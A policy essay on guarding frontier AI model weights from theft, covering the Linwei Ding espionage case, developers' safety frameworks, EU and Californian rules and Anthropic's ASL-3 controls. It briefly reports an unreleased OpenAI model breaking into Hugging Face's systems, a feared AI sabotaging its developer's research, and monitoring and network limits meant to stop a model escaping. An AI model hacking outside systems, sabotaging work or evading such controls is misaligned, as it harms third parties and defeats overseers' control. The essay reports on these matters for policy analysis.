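The clearest case of AI espionage for China's benefit is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began founding one of his own.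 He told potential investors that he knew how to build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He resigned within two weeks of moving the documents onto his own computer in December 2023.

The documents described the computers on which Google trains and runs its models, including its custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a special network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The Justice Department's list includes no model weights, so a rule about weights would not have covered anything Ding took. But his documents would complement stolen weights for China, because a thief of weights lacks the ability to run a large model at scale.

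Ding seems to have sought out his ties to the Chinese state himself. He applied for a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the programmes through which China encourages experts to move to the country, and wrote that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing power. The evidence at trial showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government, but the Justice Department does not describe any order from Beijing. A volunteer like Ding is still dangerous, because he already has access and the state only has to reward him afterwards.

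The best-known break-in at a developer was at OpenAI. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and no customer information had been stolen. Aschenbrenner, who still worked there, wrote to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep the Chinese government from stealing its secrets.

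Gladstone AI, the consultancy that Arnold cites, gives a vaguer account. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* (April 2025) reports that Gladstone's researchers spent a year studying data-centre security and learned from officials and operators that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. The article does not identify the company or the attackers, and "intellectual property" could mean weights, methods or something else. At most, the case suggests that the public record is incomplete.

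OpenAI has warned its staff that outsiders might offer them money, listen in on them in cafes or try to seduce them, and Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. One scenario for OpenAI's staff involves a friendly stranger at a playground who turns out to be a spy. Not every threat comes from China. In October 2026, federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer over a recorder hidden in an OpenAI conference room. OpenAI has no indication that he gained illegitimate access to weights, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox article.

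### Why the public knows of so few stolen weights

Alper's Reuters report in September 2026 noted that few cases of stolen weights are known. That is reassuring only if the public would probably hear of a theft. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China has already stolen a leading model's weights. If the public would learn of nine in ten such thefts, the absence of a public report should lower that estimate to about 4 per cent. If the public would learn of only one in ten, the estimate should fall to about 28 per cent.

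The second figure is probably closer for operations by intelligence agencies, since RAND's experts said such attacks rarely become public. The break-in at OpenAI took more than a year to become public, although the company knew about it and thought the hacker posed no threat to national security. Copying weights also leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice the theft.

That doesn't mean there are many hidden thefts. Randy Watt, whose firm does security assessments for companies, told Mint that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". Nobody can check this rule of thumb, and Watt sells protection against spies.

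Chinese companies' own models provide better evidence. The smallest gap between American and Chinese models that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is four months. If a Chinese company had released a freshly stolen model, or a close copy, the gap would have fallen to near zero. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax would also have had little reason to collect 16 million answers from Claude through fake accounts for distillation if they had held its weights. It is therefore unlikely that Chinese companies have had the weights of the newest American models and used them commercially.

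This evidence has a large gap, because an intelligence agency could steal a model for its own hackers without telling any company, and the theft would not show up in the benchmarks Epoch AI uses to measure the lead. The lack of visible effects is fairly reassuring so far about the commercial race, but it means little for the risks from cyberattacks or weapons.

The lack of reported thefts so far is also a poor guide to the next few years. According to Newsit, the Financial Times' two sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, too low to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. If China has the means to steal the weights, whether it does so depends on how much it wants them, and the reward for stealing them rises as models get better at research.

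### China's fear of losing its own models

Chinese officials have also begun to worry about theft of China's own AI technology. In mid-2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. One source said that officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under China's national security law. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reports that Beijing is weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

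These plans suggest that Beijing now sees leading models as national assets. That leaves less reason for the comfort Aschenbrenner took in 2024 from Beijing's apparent lack of interest in AGI. A government that would treat the theft of its own models as a threat to national security probably understands what it could gain by taking someone else's. The plans don't prove that Beijing has ordered such a theft, since a country can protect its own technology without stealing anyone else's, and American officials are tightening controls too.

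American developers can now freely study the weights that Chinese companies publish, but the restrictions could end this. That would make it harder to follow Chinese progress or to detect signs that a Chinese model drew on a stolen one. Two of Reuters' sources said that officials were still discussing the scope of the restrictions, which might apply only to future models.

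## Which thieves the frameworks require developers to stop

For weight security to protect the American lead, the frameworks have to cover China's intelligence agencies, the thieves most able to steal a well-guarded model. None of the main American developers appears to have firmly promised to stop them. Anthropic and Google recommend defences against states for some very capable models, but neither commits to building them alone. The other developers either promise only to stop criminals and insiders or don't say which thieves they mean.

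### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has published the most detailed list of thieves in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version of its safety framework that took effect on 14 May 2025. The policy grouped protections into standards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2, the default, was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. Either of two abilities could trigger the stricter ASL-3 security rules. One was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it.

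The ASL-3 Security Standard covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, state hackers who use ordinary techniques on many targets at once and, within limits, Anthropic's own employees. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with a new chain of exploits or by getting an employee to work for them. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can devise attacks using flaws that nobody else knows about.

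Anthropic left these attackers out because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. A government with its own weapons scientists learns little from a model that can guide a student. Comparing the harm a thief could do with and without the model makes sense for preventing catastrophes, but not for keeping the American lead. A state with its own chips, engineers and AI companies has more to gain from the best American model than any criminal does, even if it learns nothing new about weapons.

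The 2025 policy was strict within its scope. Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights if the model needed ASL-3 security and the company could provide neither that standard nor an equally good temporary measure. It also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place. It expected to need five to ten per cent of its employees in security or related work.

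The policy did call for at least ASL-4 security, a higher level meant to prevent theft by state-level attackers, once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic defined this as two years of average progress, at the pace of 2018 to early 2024, within a single year. It estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year over that period, so two years of progress meant a rise of roughly 1,000-fold. RAND's figures imply only fifteenfold growth a year, mainly because Anthropic also counted improvements that developers make to a model after its main training. Anthropic had not specified which measures ASL-4 would require when it rewrote the policy.

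Anthropic also once committed to protect against distillation, but in October 2024 it removed that commitment from its ASL-2 Security Standard, reasoning that models at that level had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. A model too weak to help with weapons can still be well worth copying, though, and about sixteen months later Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale.

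### Employees who can reach the weights

The May 2025 version also narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 requires protection against. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic defined a basic insider as someone with neither permanent nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access or can request temporary access. The standard covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones. It therefore leaves out an engineer who uses her own login to copy a model for a friend's start-up, even if she has no special skill and no government is involved.

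Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that triggers ASL-3. For weapons, it feared that large numbers of people could use a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, was more likely than theft to cause this. It thought the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much. For a model that could do a junior researcher's job, Anthropic mainly feared that the model would sabotage the company's work, which requires no theft.

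An objection to the argument about weapons is that one employee could post the weights online, where anybody could download them. Anthropic would presumably answer that so few people could do this that the risk stays small. But a single theft is enough to damage the American lead, and the fewer people who could steal the weights, the more a state will spend to recruit one of them. ASL-3 resembles RAND's SL3 in its protection against outside criminals but requires much less protection against the people a Chinese agency would most want to recruit.

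A developer may guard against thieves that its framework does not require it to stop. In October 2024 Anthropic described the measures it planned for ASL-3, without committing to them. They included ending permanent access to the weights for privileged staff, requiring a colleague's approval for temporary access, planting fake weights as bait, and sweeping offices for listening devices. All of these would hinder a disloyal engineer. The 2025 policy committed Anthropic to strengthen its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher levels.

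### Security against states becomes a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of 24 February, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that the danger to society depends on all developers, and that if one company paused to improve safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore declined to commit alone to everything it recommends for the industry. Those recommendations now include protection against states.

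For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it asks the rest of the industry only for precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could help expert teams create new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse of these models.

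Anthropic also recommends SL4 for models that could double the pace of AI progress. This recommendation explicitly covers theft by users backed by top-tier states and by employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is to run research projects on "unprecedented levels of security" against the best-resourced attackers, and to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development that an AI system would search for threats. It announced in April that it had launched the research projects. Its 2025 policy would have required at least ASL-4 security for a model this capable. The 2026 policy instead has a programme to work out how to stop states and a recommendation that all developers stop them.

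Anthropic's description of this threshold is the part of the frameworks closest to the concerns of people who want to protect the American lead. It covers AI that automates or greatly accelerates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset "the global balance of power". Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI, but so far the company tests only for AI research.

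But the same passage shows that Anthropic has a different aim. It recommends defending against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, and adds that developers inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. A Chinese company that joined the regime, submitted to inspections and kept every safety rule would still have just as much to gain commercially from stealing an American model. Someone worried about catastrophe could stop guarding against that company, but someone worried about the American lead could not. If only American companies joined, the exemption would serve both aims, because developers would still be guarding against China.

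Later versions do not seem to have restored the requirement. In version 3.1, of 2 April, Anthropic clarified that doubling the pace of progress refers to AI capabilities as a whole, not to researchers' productivity. In version 3.2, it gave the trust that helps to oversee the company more say over outside reviews. In version 3.3, of 26 May, it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. That was still the newest version on Anthropic's list at the start of July. Some of Anthropic's commitments also depend on what its competitors do.

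### Google's recommended levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bases its rules on RAND's scale. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, recommends a security level for each threshold. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could cause severe harm in the wrong hands, by helping with weapons or cyberattacks or by manipulating people on a large scale. Google created this level by starting from RAND's SL2 and adding protection against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Its examples include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks, and tests in which friendly hackers imitate the most persistent hacking groups.

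Google stops short of SL3 for weapons because it judges that the people who would gain most from the model's help have too few resources to mount an SL3-class theft. On cyberattacks, it concedes that well-resourced states might want such a model, but argues that stronger security and its "costs to innovation" are probably not warranted because defenders could also use AI and society could adapt after a theft. Google thus explicitly accepts some risk of theft by states. It may be right about the damage to computer networks, but it did not weigh how much such a theft would help a foreign rival.

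Google recommends stronger security, at SL3, for a model whose use has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It chose no higher level partly because it expects the acceleration to come from many models working inside a company's own tools and routines, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. That reasoning is fair for criminal gangs. Chinese developers, however, have their own tools and routines and could use a stolen model with them, though probably less smoothly than its maker.

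SL4 applies once a model can replace any Google team working on better AI, at about the same cost. Google considers exceptional security worthwhile then, even if it slows innovation, because a thief with enough chips could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities. Google adds that the whole frontier AI field must adopt SL4.

All these levels are recommendations, and Google allows itself to accept less. It may go ahead with a model whose security is below the recommended level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It also follows the goals of RAND's levels rather than the specific measures RAND suggested. However, Google expects its actual security to often exceed its recommendations, and it already has a large security organisation for its other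 businesses.

Google argues that its recommendations work only if everybody follows them. This is largely true for dangerous abilities, because a terrorist needs only one copy from the least careful developer. It is partly true for the lead over China. Suppose Google's best model is six months ahead of the best Chinese model and another American company's is five months ahead. If China can easily steal the other company's model, perfect security at Google preserves one month of the lead. If Google were three months ahead of the other company, it would preserve three. A developer well ahead of all its competitors therefore has good reason to guard its weights to protect the lead, even if nobody else does.

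### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks, and neither names the outside attackers it should stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its policy on severe risks, sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that reaching High in any of these areas triggers security controls. For self-improvement, High means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This trigger comes earlier than Anthropic's and Google's thresholds for SL4, which helps protect the American lead because such a model would already be valuable to a Chinese competitor.

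On paper, the framework is also strict about models at the Critical level. OpenAI requires safeguards while such a model is still in development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. Aschenbrenner predicted that a company would have to choose between stopping and continuing if it built a very capable model before its security was ready, and OpenAI's rule requires it to stop. But AI Lab Watch points out that when OpenAI wrote the rule, it had not worked out what Critical security would consist of. The company could later settle on a standard that stops criminals but not states, and the rule would then allow development to continue.

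OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI judged Astra against its existing Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was revising the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet.

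OpenAI's rewrite of its safety rules may not do much about theft by states. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was responding to its finding that Astra might be Critical and to an attack in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main new measure Constantin describes is monitoring that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes if a model does something worrying. Some defences against a model that tries to escape, such as limits on outgoing connections, also hinder a human thief, but others, such as reading a model's internal signals, would not catch a spy.

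OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The security section has no capability threshold, so its protections apply to every model the framework covers. They include encrypting unreleased weights, requiring more than one person to approve access, logging that access, and restricting outgoing connections by default. To guard against insiders, OpenAI screens and trains its staff and looks for unusual activity. Outside assessors check its protections against general industry standards for information security.

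These measures are sensible, and several also appear on RAND's scale, but they don't make clear whether OpenAI means to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The document defines the risks it addresses as severe harms, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A theft that gave a Chinese company OpenAI's best model could cost OpenAI far more than $1 billion, but the definition doesn't seem to include that loss, because it would come from the theft rather than from anything the model did.

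### The other large American developers

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that reached the "high" threshold and would limit access to a core research team. At the "critical" threshold, Meta would stop development and protect the model against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The framework named no class of attacker. The commercial condition lets Meta settle for weaker security when strong security would be expensive, as security against states always is.

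xAI, also known as SpaceXAI, stated in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to keep critical information about its models from a motivated non-state actor. That is a clear standard that doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is, and it excludes Chinese agencies just as clearly. Microsoft, in February 2025, promised to protect models with a high level of risk against most cybercrime groups and insiders. For critical models it foresaw stricter measures, such as hardened workstations and physical limits on data leaving the network, but admitted that the industry still had to develop suitable defences.

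In the same month, Amazon promised to apply security measures against unauthorised access to a model's weights once the model crossed one of its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. It did not specify which thieves the measures should stop. NVIDIA's framework restricts access to the weights of frontier models to essential staff before release, and it does not specify any thieves either. This omission matters less for NVIDIA than for the others, since the company publishes the weights of many of its models.

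| Developer and rule | What triggers it | Thieves it should stop | Thieves left out | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy (since replaced) | Help for novices with weapons of mass destruction; AI that can do a junior researcher's job | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights, untargeted state hacking | States that target Anthropic; employees who can get access to the weights | Yes, with a duty to pause training |
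| Anthropic, 2026 policy, own plan | Help for novices with known chemical or biological weapons | As in the 2025 policy | As in the 2025 policy | Plan to maintain or improve ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy, advice to the industry | Help for expert teams with new weapons; AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Well-resourced attackers, up to top-tier states (about SL4) | Developers inside a shared safety regime | Recommendation |
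| Google, misuse | Severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers (SL2+) | States | Recommendation, with exceptions |
| Google, faster AI research | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders (SL3) | States | Recommendation, with exceptions |
| Google, automated AI research | AI that can replace any Google team working on better AI | Most standard state operations (SL4) | States' top-priority operations | Recommendation to the whole field |
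| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | None named | None named | Yes; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified its controls |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | None | Insiders; no outside attacker named | None named | Yes, but in general terms |
| Meta, 2025 | High or critical risk | None named | None named | Yes, at critical as far as commercially practicable |
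| xAI, 2025 | None | Motivated non-state actors | States | Statement of existing security |
| Microsoft, 2025 | High risk | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | States not mentioned | Yes; measures for critical risk unfinished |
| Amazon, 2025 | A critical threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | None named | None named | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Frontier abilities before release | None named | None named | Yes, in general terms |

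"Yes" in the last column means only that the company has promised to follow the rule. A company can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did with its rule on ASL-4, and only the law can stop it from breaking a published promise.

### What European and Californian law add

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of these texts that requires a company to specify which attackers its security measures should withstand. Signatories must set a security goal that covers outside non-state attackers, insiders and any other attackers they should expect, given their models' current and expected capabilities. A developer of the world's best model would find it hard to argue that it does not expect Chinese agencies to be interested. However, the code doesn't mention states by name, and it leaves the first judgement about which other attackers to expect to the company.

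OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these duties, and Meta refused to sign. The EU's AI Act still requires Meta to provide adequate cybersecurity for its most capable models, but the Act's instructions are less detailed than the code's. The code requires a goal that covers insiders, so Anthropic can't ignore them entirely in Europe, though the code doesn't require companies to stop every one. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal duties that go beyond its own policy.

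OpenAI lists its security measures under four headings that match headings in an appendix to the code, but its document contains no security goal that names outside attackers. This may not breach the code, because OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of a fuller framework for the European authorities, and the full version may name them. If it does, European officials know which thieves OpenAI is trying to stop, but the American public and most of Congress do not.

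The code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for protecting the lead as well as for safety, since China would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one it can download. The exemption doesn't cover models that are weaker only than private Chinese ones, so a developer might still have to guard a model that China has already secretly surpassed.

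California's Senate Bill 53 sets fewer requirements about attackers but more clearly covers the models China would most like to steal. Developers must describe their cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, whereas the European rules cover models placed on the European market and may not cover one that a company only uses in-house. The California law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because training compute is a rough guide to a model's overall ability, the compute threshold is better suited to protecting the lead than a test of whether a model could help with weapons.

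California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its published framework. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because the state can enforce a precise promise more easily than a general one. OpenAI chose its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, for the California law. So the state can presumably hold the company to its general statements about encryption and access, but perhaps not to its rule about halting development at the Critical level.

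California and the EU also treat a completed theft differently. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or injury. If a Chinese agency copied the best American model and used it to help Chinese engineers, the developer would probably have no duty to tell California. The European code lists the theft of weights among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report to the EU's AI Office, normally within five days of learning of them. The EU might therefore learn of a theft that weakens the American lead before any American government does.

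### How well the rules fit the aim of keeping the lead

The danger thresholds are a smaller obstacle to protecting the American lead in late 2026 than they were when companies wrote them. The lead depends on the best models, and the best American models have now crossed at least one of their developers' thresholds. Astra has reached OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, and Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections to its leading models. A company's best model could in theory excel at everything except dangerous tasks, but such cases are now rare.

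The level of protection that each threshold triggers is a bigger problem. If a model made AI research one and a half times as fast, its theft would permanently cut a six-month lead to four months, by the arithmetic for stolen models that speed up research and assuming both countries could use it equally well. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends defences against states only at twice the normal pace. Google would probably recommend SL3, which covers criminals and insiders. Losing two months would matter a great deal to someone who values the lead, but this model would fall below both companies' AI-research thresholds for SL4.

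The timing of tests also matters, because a model is worth stealing as soon as its training ends, and sometimes earlier. Google does its full assessment of dangerous abilities before a model's first release outside the company, with lighter checks along the way. A framework meant to protect the American lead would need its strongest protection in place before training, because moving finished weights to a safer system doesn't recover a copy that has already been stolen. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on models still in development come closer to this.

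The frameworks cover some Chinese thieves. Anthropic's ASL-3 includes corporate spies, so the company has committed to resisting a Chinese company that uses its own hackers to try to steal Claude's weights without help from Beijing. ASL-3 also covers state hackers who use the same attack on hundreds of companies. Google's SL2+ should stop a similar Chinese company, even a well-funded one, unless it recruits a well-placed employee. Before such protections existed, a state might have succeeded with a routine attack costing a few thousand dollars.

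Against a targeted operation, these defences mainly increase the resources an attacker needs. Chinese agencies have enough to carry out attacks that get past SL3, but whatever they use against an AI company is unavailable for other targets. Security designed to stop criminals could therefore protect a model that Beijing finds merely useful, but is likely to fail if Beijing makes the model a priority, which is the case that worries Aschenbrenner and Khanna most.

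Since a model can stay dangerous after Chinese companies have overtaken it, the frameworks may also protect it for longer than the lead requires. The extra years harm the lead only through their cost. Google could also relax security too early, because its framework makes an exception when competitors protect comparable models no better. If the competitor is American and has weak security, Google could lower its own defences to match, leaving China with two easy targets.

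The frameworks therefore mostly fail to cover theft by China's intelligence agencies but partly cover theft by its companies. Developers can do more than the frameworks require, and those that want to keep their lead over American competitors have commercial reasons to. However, an official relying on the published rules would have only recommendations against intelligence agencies, the thieves that matter most.

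Anthropic and Google both attribute their reluctance to what other developers might do, and both would rather see SL4 adopted across the industry. A law requiring SL4 of every American developer above a certain size would remove that objection within the United States. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and it prefers national regulations that match across countries. For safety, such rules would have to cover Chinese developers too. They could leave Chinese developers out and still protect the American lead, because the threat to the lead is Chinese agencies getting into American companies, however well Chinese companies protect their own models.

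## How far developers have met their security requirements

Almost everything the public knows about how well AI developers guard their weights comes from the developers themselves. They have good reason to keep the details secret, since a list of weak points would help a thief, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has met its requirements or only claims to have. Anthropic has published more than its competitors, so most of the evidence, including evidence of failures, concerns Anthropic. This doesn't show that its security is worse.

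### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed the standard, but it could no longer rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main account of its preparations, reports more than 100 new controls.

Anthropic requires two-party authorisation for access to its model weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. A hacker who takes over a single account therefore shouldn't be able to reach the weights. Anthropic also lets employees' computers run only approved software. Some changes to its most sensitive code need extra reviews, and Claude helps with the routine ones to save engineers time.

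Anthropic considered its cap on outgoing data the most experimental of these measures. In May 2025 it called the cap "preliminary" and expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, so they were evidently not that low when the standard came into force. Anthropic has since said that the cap makes copying slower and easier to detect, but it has given no figure.

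To make the theft of five terabytes of model weights take at least 30 days, a company would have to cap outgoing traffic at roughly 15 megabits a second, about as much as a few video streams use. Because text is compact, that cap would still, in principle, allow about 480,000 tokens of answers a second, enough to serve many customers. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's cap is anywhere near that strict.

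Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also holds general information security certificates, some of which require audits, and pays experts to attack its systems. However, it didn't name the auditors or give their findings, and a design review can't show that the company implemented the controls. The standard required Anthropic only to have plans for audits, not to pass one.

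Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above its own minimum of five per cent. It also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses", cases in which a person or system can get around a rule. Each could give a thief a way in, and Anthropic didn't say how many there were.

Earlier that month, on 14 May, Anthropic had narrowed the standard's requirement for protection against insiders. The timing raises the suspicion that the company could not have met the older wording. Anthropic gave a different reason for the change, but nobody outside the company can check whether it would have complied with the older wording.

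### Whether cloud providers' staff count as insiders

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that Anthropic was probably in breach of its ASL-3 standard, which promises protection against corporate spies. Claude runs in many data centres owned by Amazon and Google, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host it too. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's staff could get almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights, for example by altering the access logs. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, because it is very hard to protect a computer from people who can open it up. He didn't think it especially reckless of Anthropic to run this risk.

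His evidence was indirect. Customers can use Claude in many regions, so he inferred that ordinary data centres hold the weights. Anthropic had also published a paper on what it would take to keep a model secure on somebody else's hardware, which he took as a sign that most data centres don't yet meet the paper's recommendations.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 everywhere it runs its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. His answer is consistent with the 2025 report, which says Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders.

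Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, replied that the attack was out of scope. The policy excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines by their access to systems that process model weights, and he read this as covering people at partner companies as well as at Anthropic. He also doubted that any of the three would try, and said his concern at this level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups.

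Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean someone who works for Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while readers of the policy expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky then narrowed his definition, saying he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights and wasn't sure why the policy refers to systems instead. Under this definition, ASL-3 does require protection against a technician at Amazon who can reach the machines but has no right to see the weights. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but added that he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security.

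A commenter described Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group examined the design, in the only independent check cited in the argument, and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Neither side could show what would happen if such an attacker targeted a machine running Claude.

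The dispute remains unsettled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) keeps the definition that caused it, which excludes anyone who can get access to "systems that process model weights".

An Amazon executive who stole Claude would not help China, and Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about six per cent. The risk to the American lead depends on how many people, in how many buildings, a Chinese agency could try to recruit. Adding cloud providers increases that number, and ASL-3 does not require protection against any of these recruits, because it excludes insiders who work for a state, whichever definition is right.

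### The Risk Reports of 2026

Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers both how dangerous its models are and how well it protects them. The February report lists ten notable controls for weights. Besides those of 2025, they include making privileged users log in again every hour, preventing anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, and refusing sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. The last of these should make a stolen employee login useless on the thief's own computer.

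Anthropic also explained that it had dropped the lists of specific controls that earlier versions of its policy required, because it found them too rigid. It kept the aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This change makes adherence harder to judge, because an auditor can check a list of controls, but whether a company is highly protected is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic makes that judgment itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that a company can always persuade itself when the decision matters enough to it.

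Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its oversight trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report. A reviewer who saw the unpublished parts could judge the security of the weights much better than the public can. No published review seems to have assessed weight security this way yet.

In February Anthropic wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and state attackers would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In August it said that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's report on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' security, so its claim about them is an informed guess. Its claim about itself is more credible, because admitting the weakness could drive away customers.

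Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse. As it adds computing power from more providers, whose security varies, it has more places to defend. Better models help attackers before companies can strengthen their defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes easier ways to get Claude's abilities, for instance by verifying customers and making distillation harder. A successful campaign against distillation, which American officials want, would therefore probably put more pressure on weight security.

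The public version omits Anthropic's caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't identify the six. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction on only one. The increase could mean that Anthropic found more weaknesses, looked harder for them, or became more careful about what it published.

By August Anthropic also had a more valuable model to guard. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2, an internal model the company doesn't plan to release, appears to be more powerful than Mythos. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic protects Model 2 with security that, by its own account, can't be expected to stop Chinese intelligence.

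### Lapses that lasted for weeks or months

The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 show how long a gap in a company's defences can go unnoticed, though none of them involved stolen weights.

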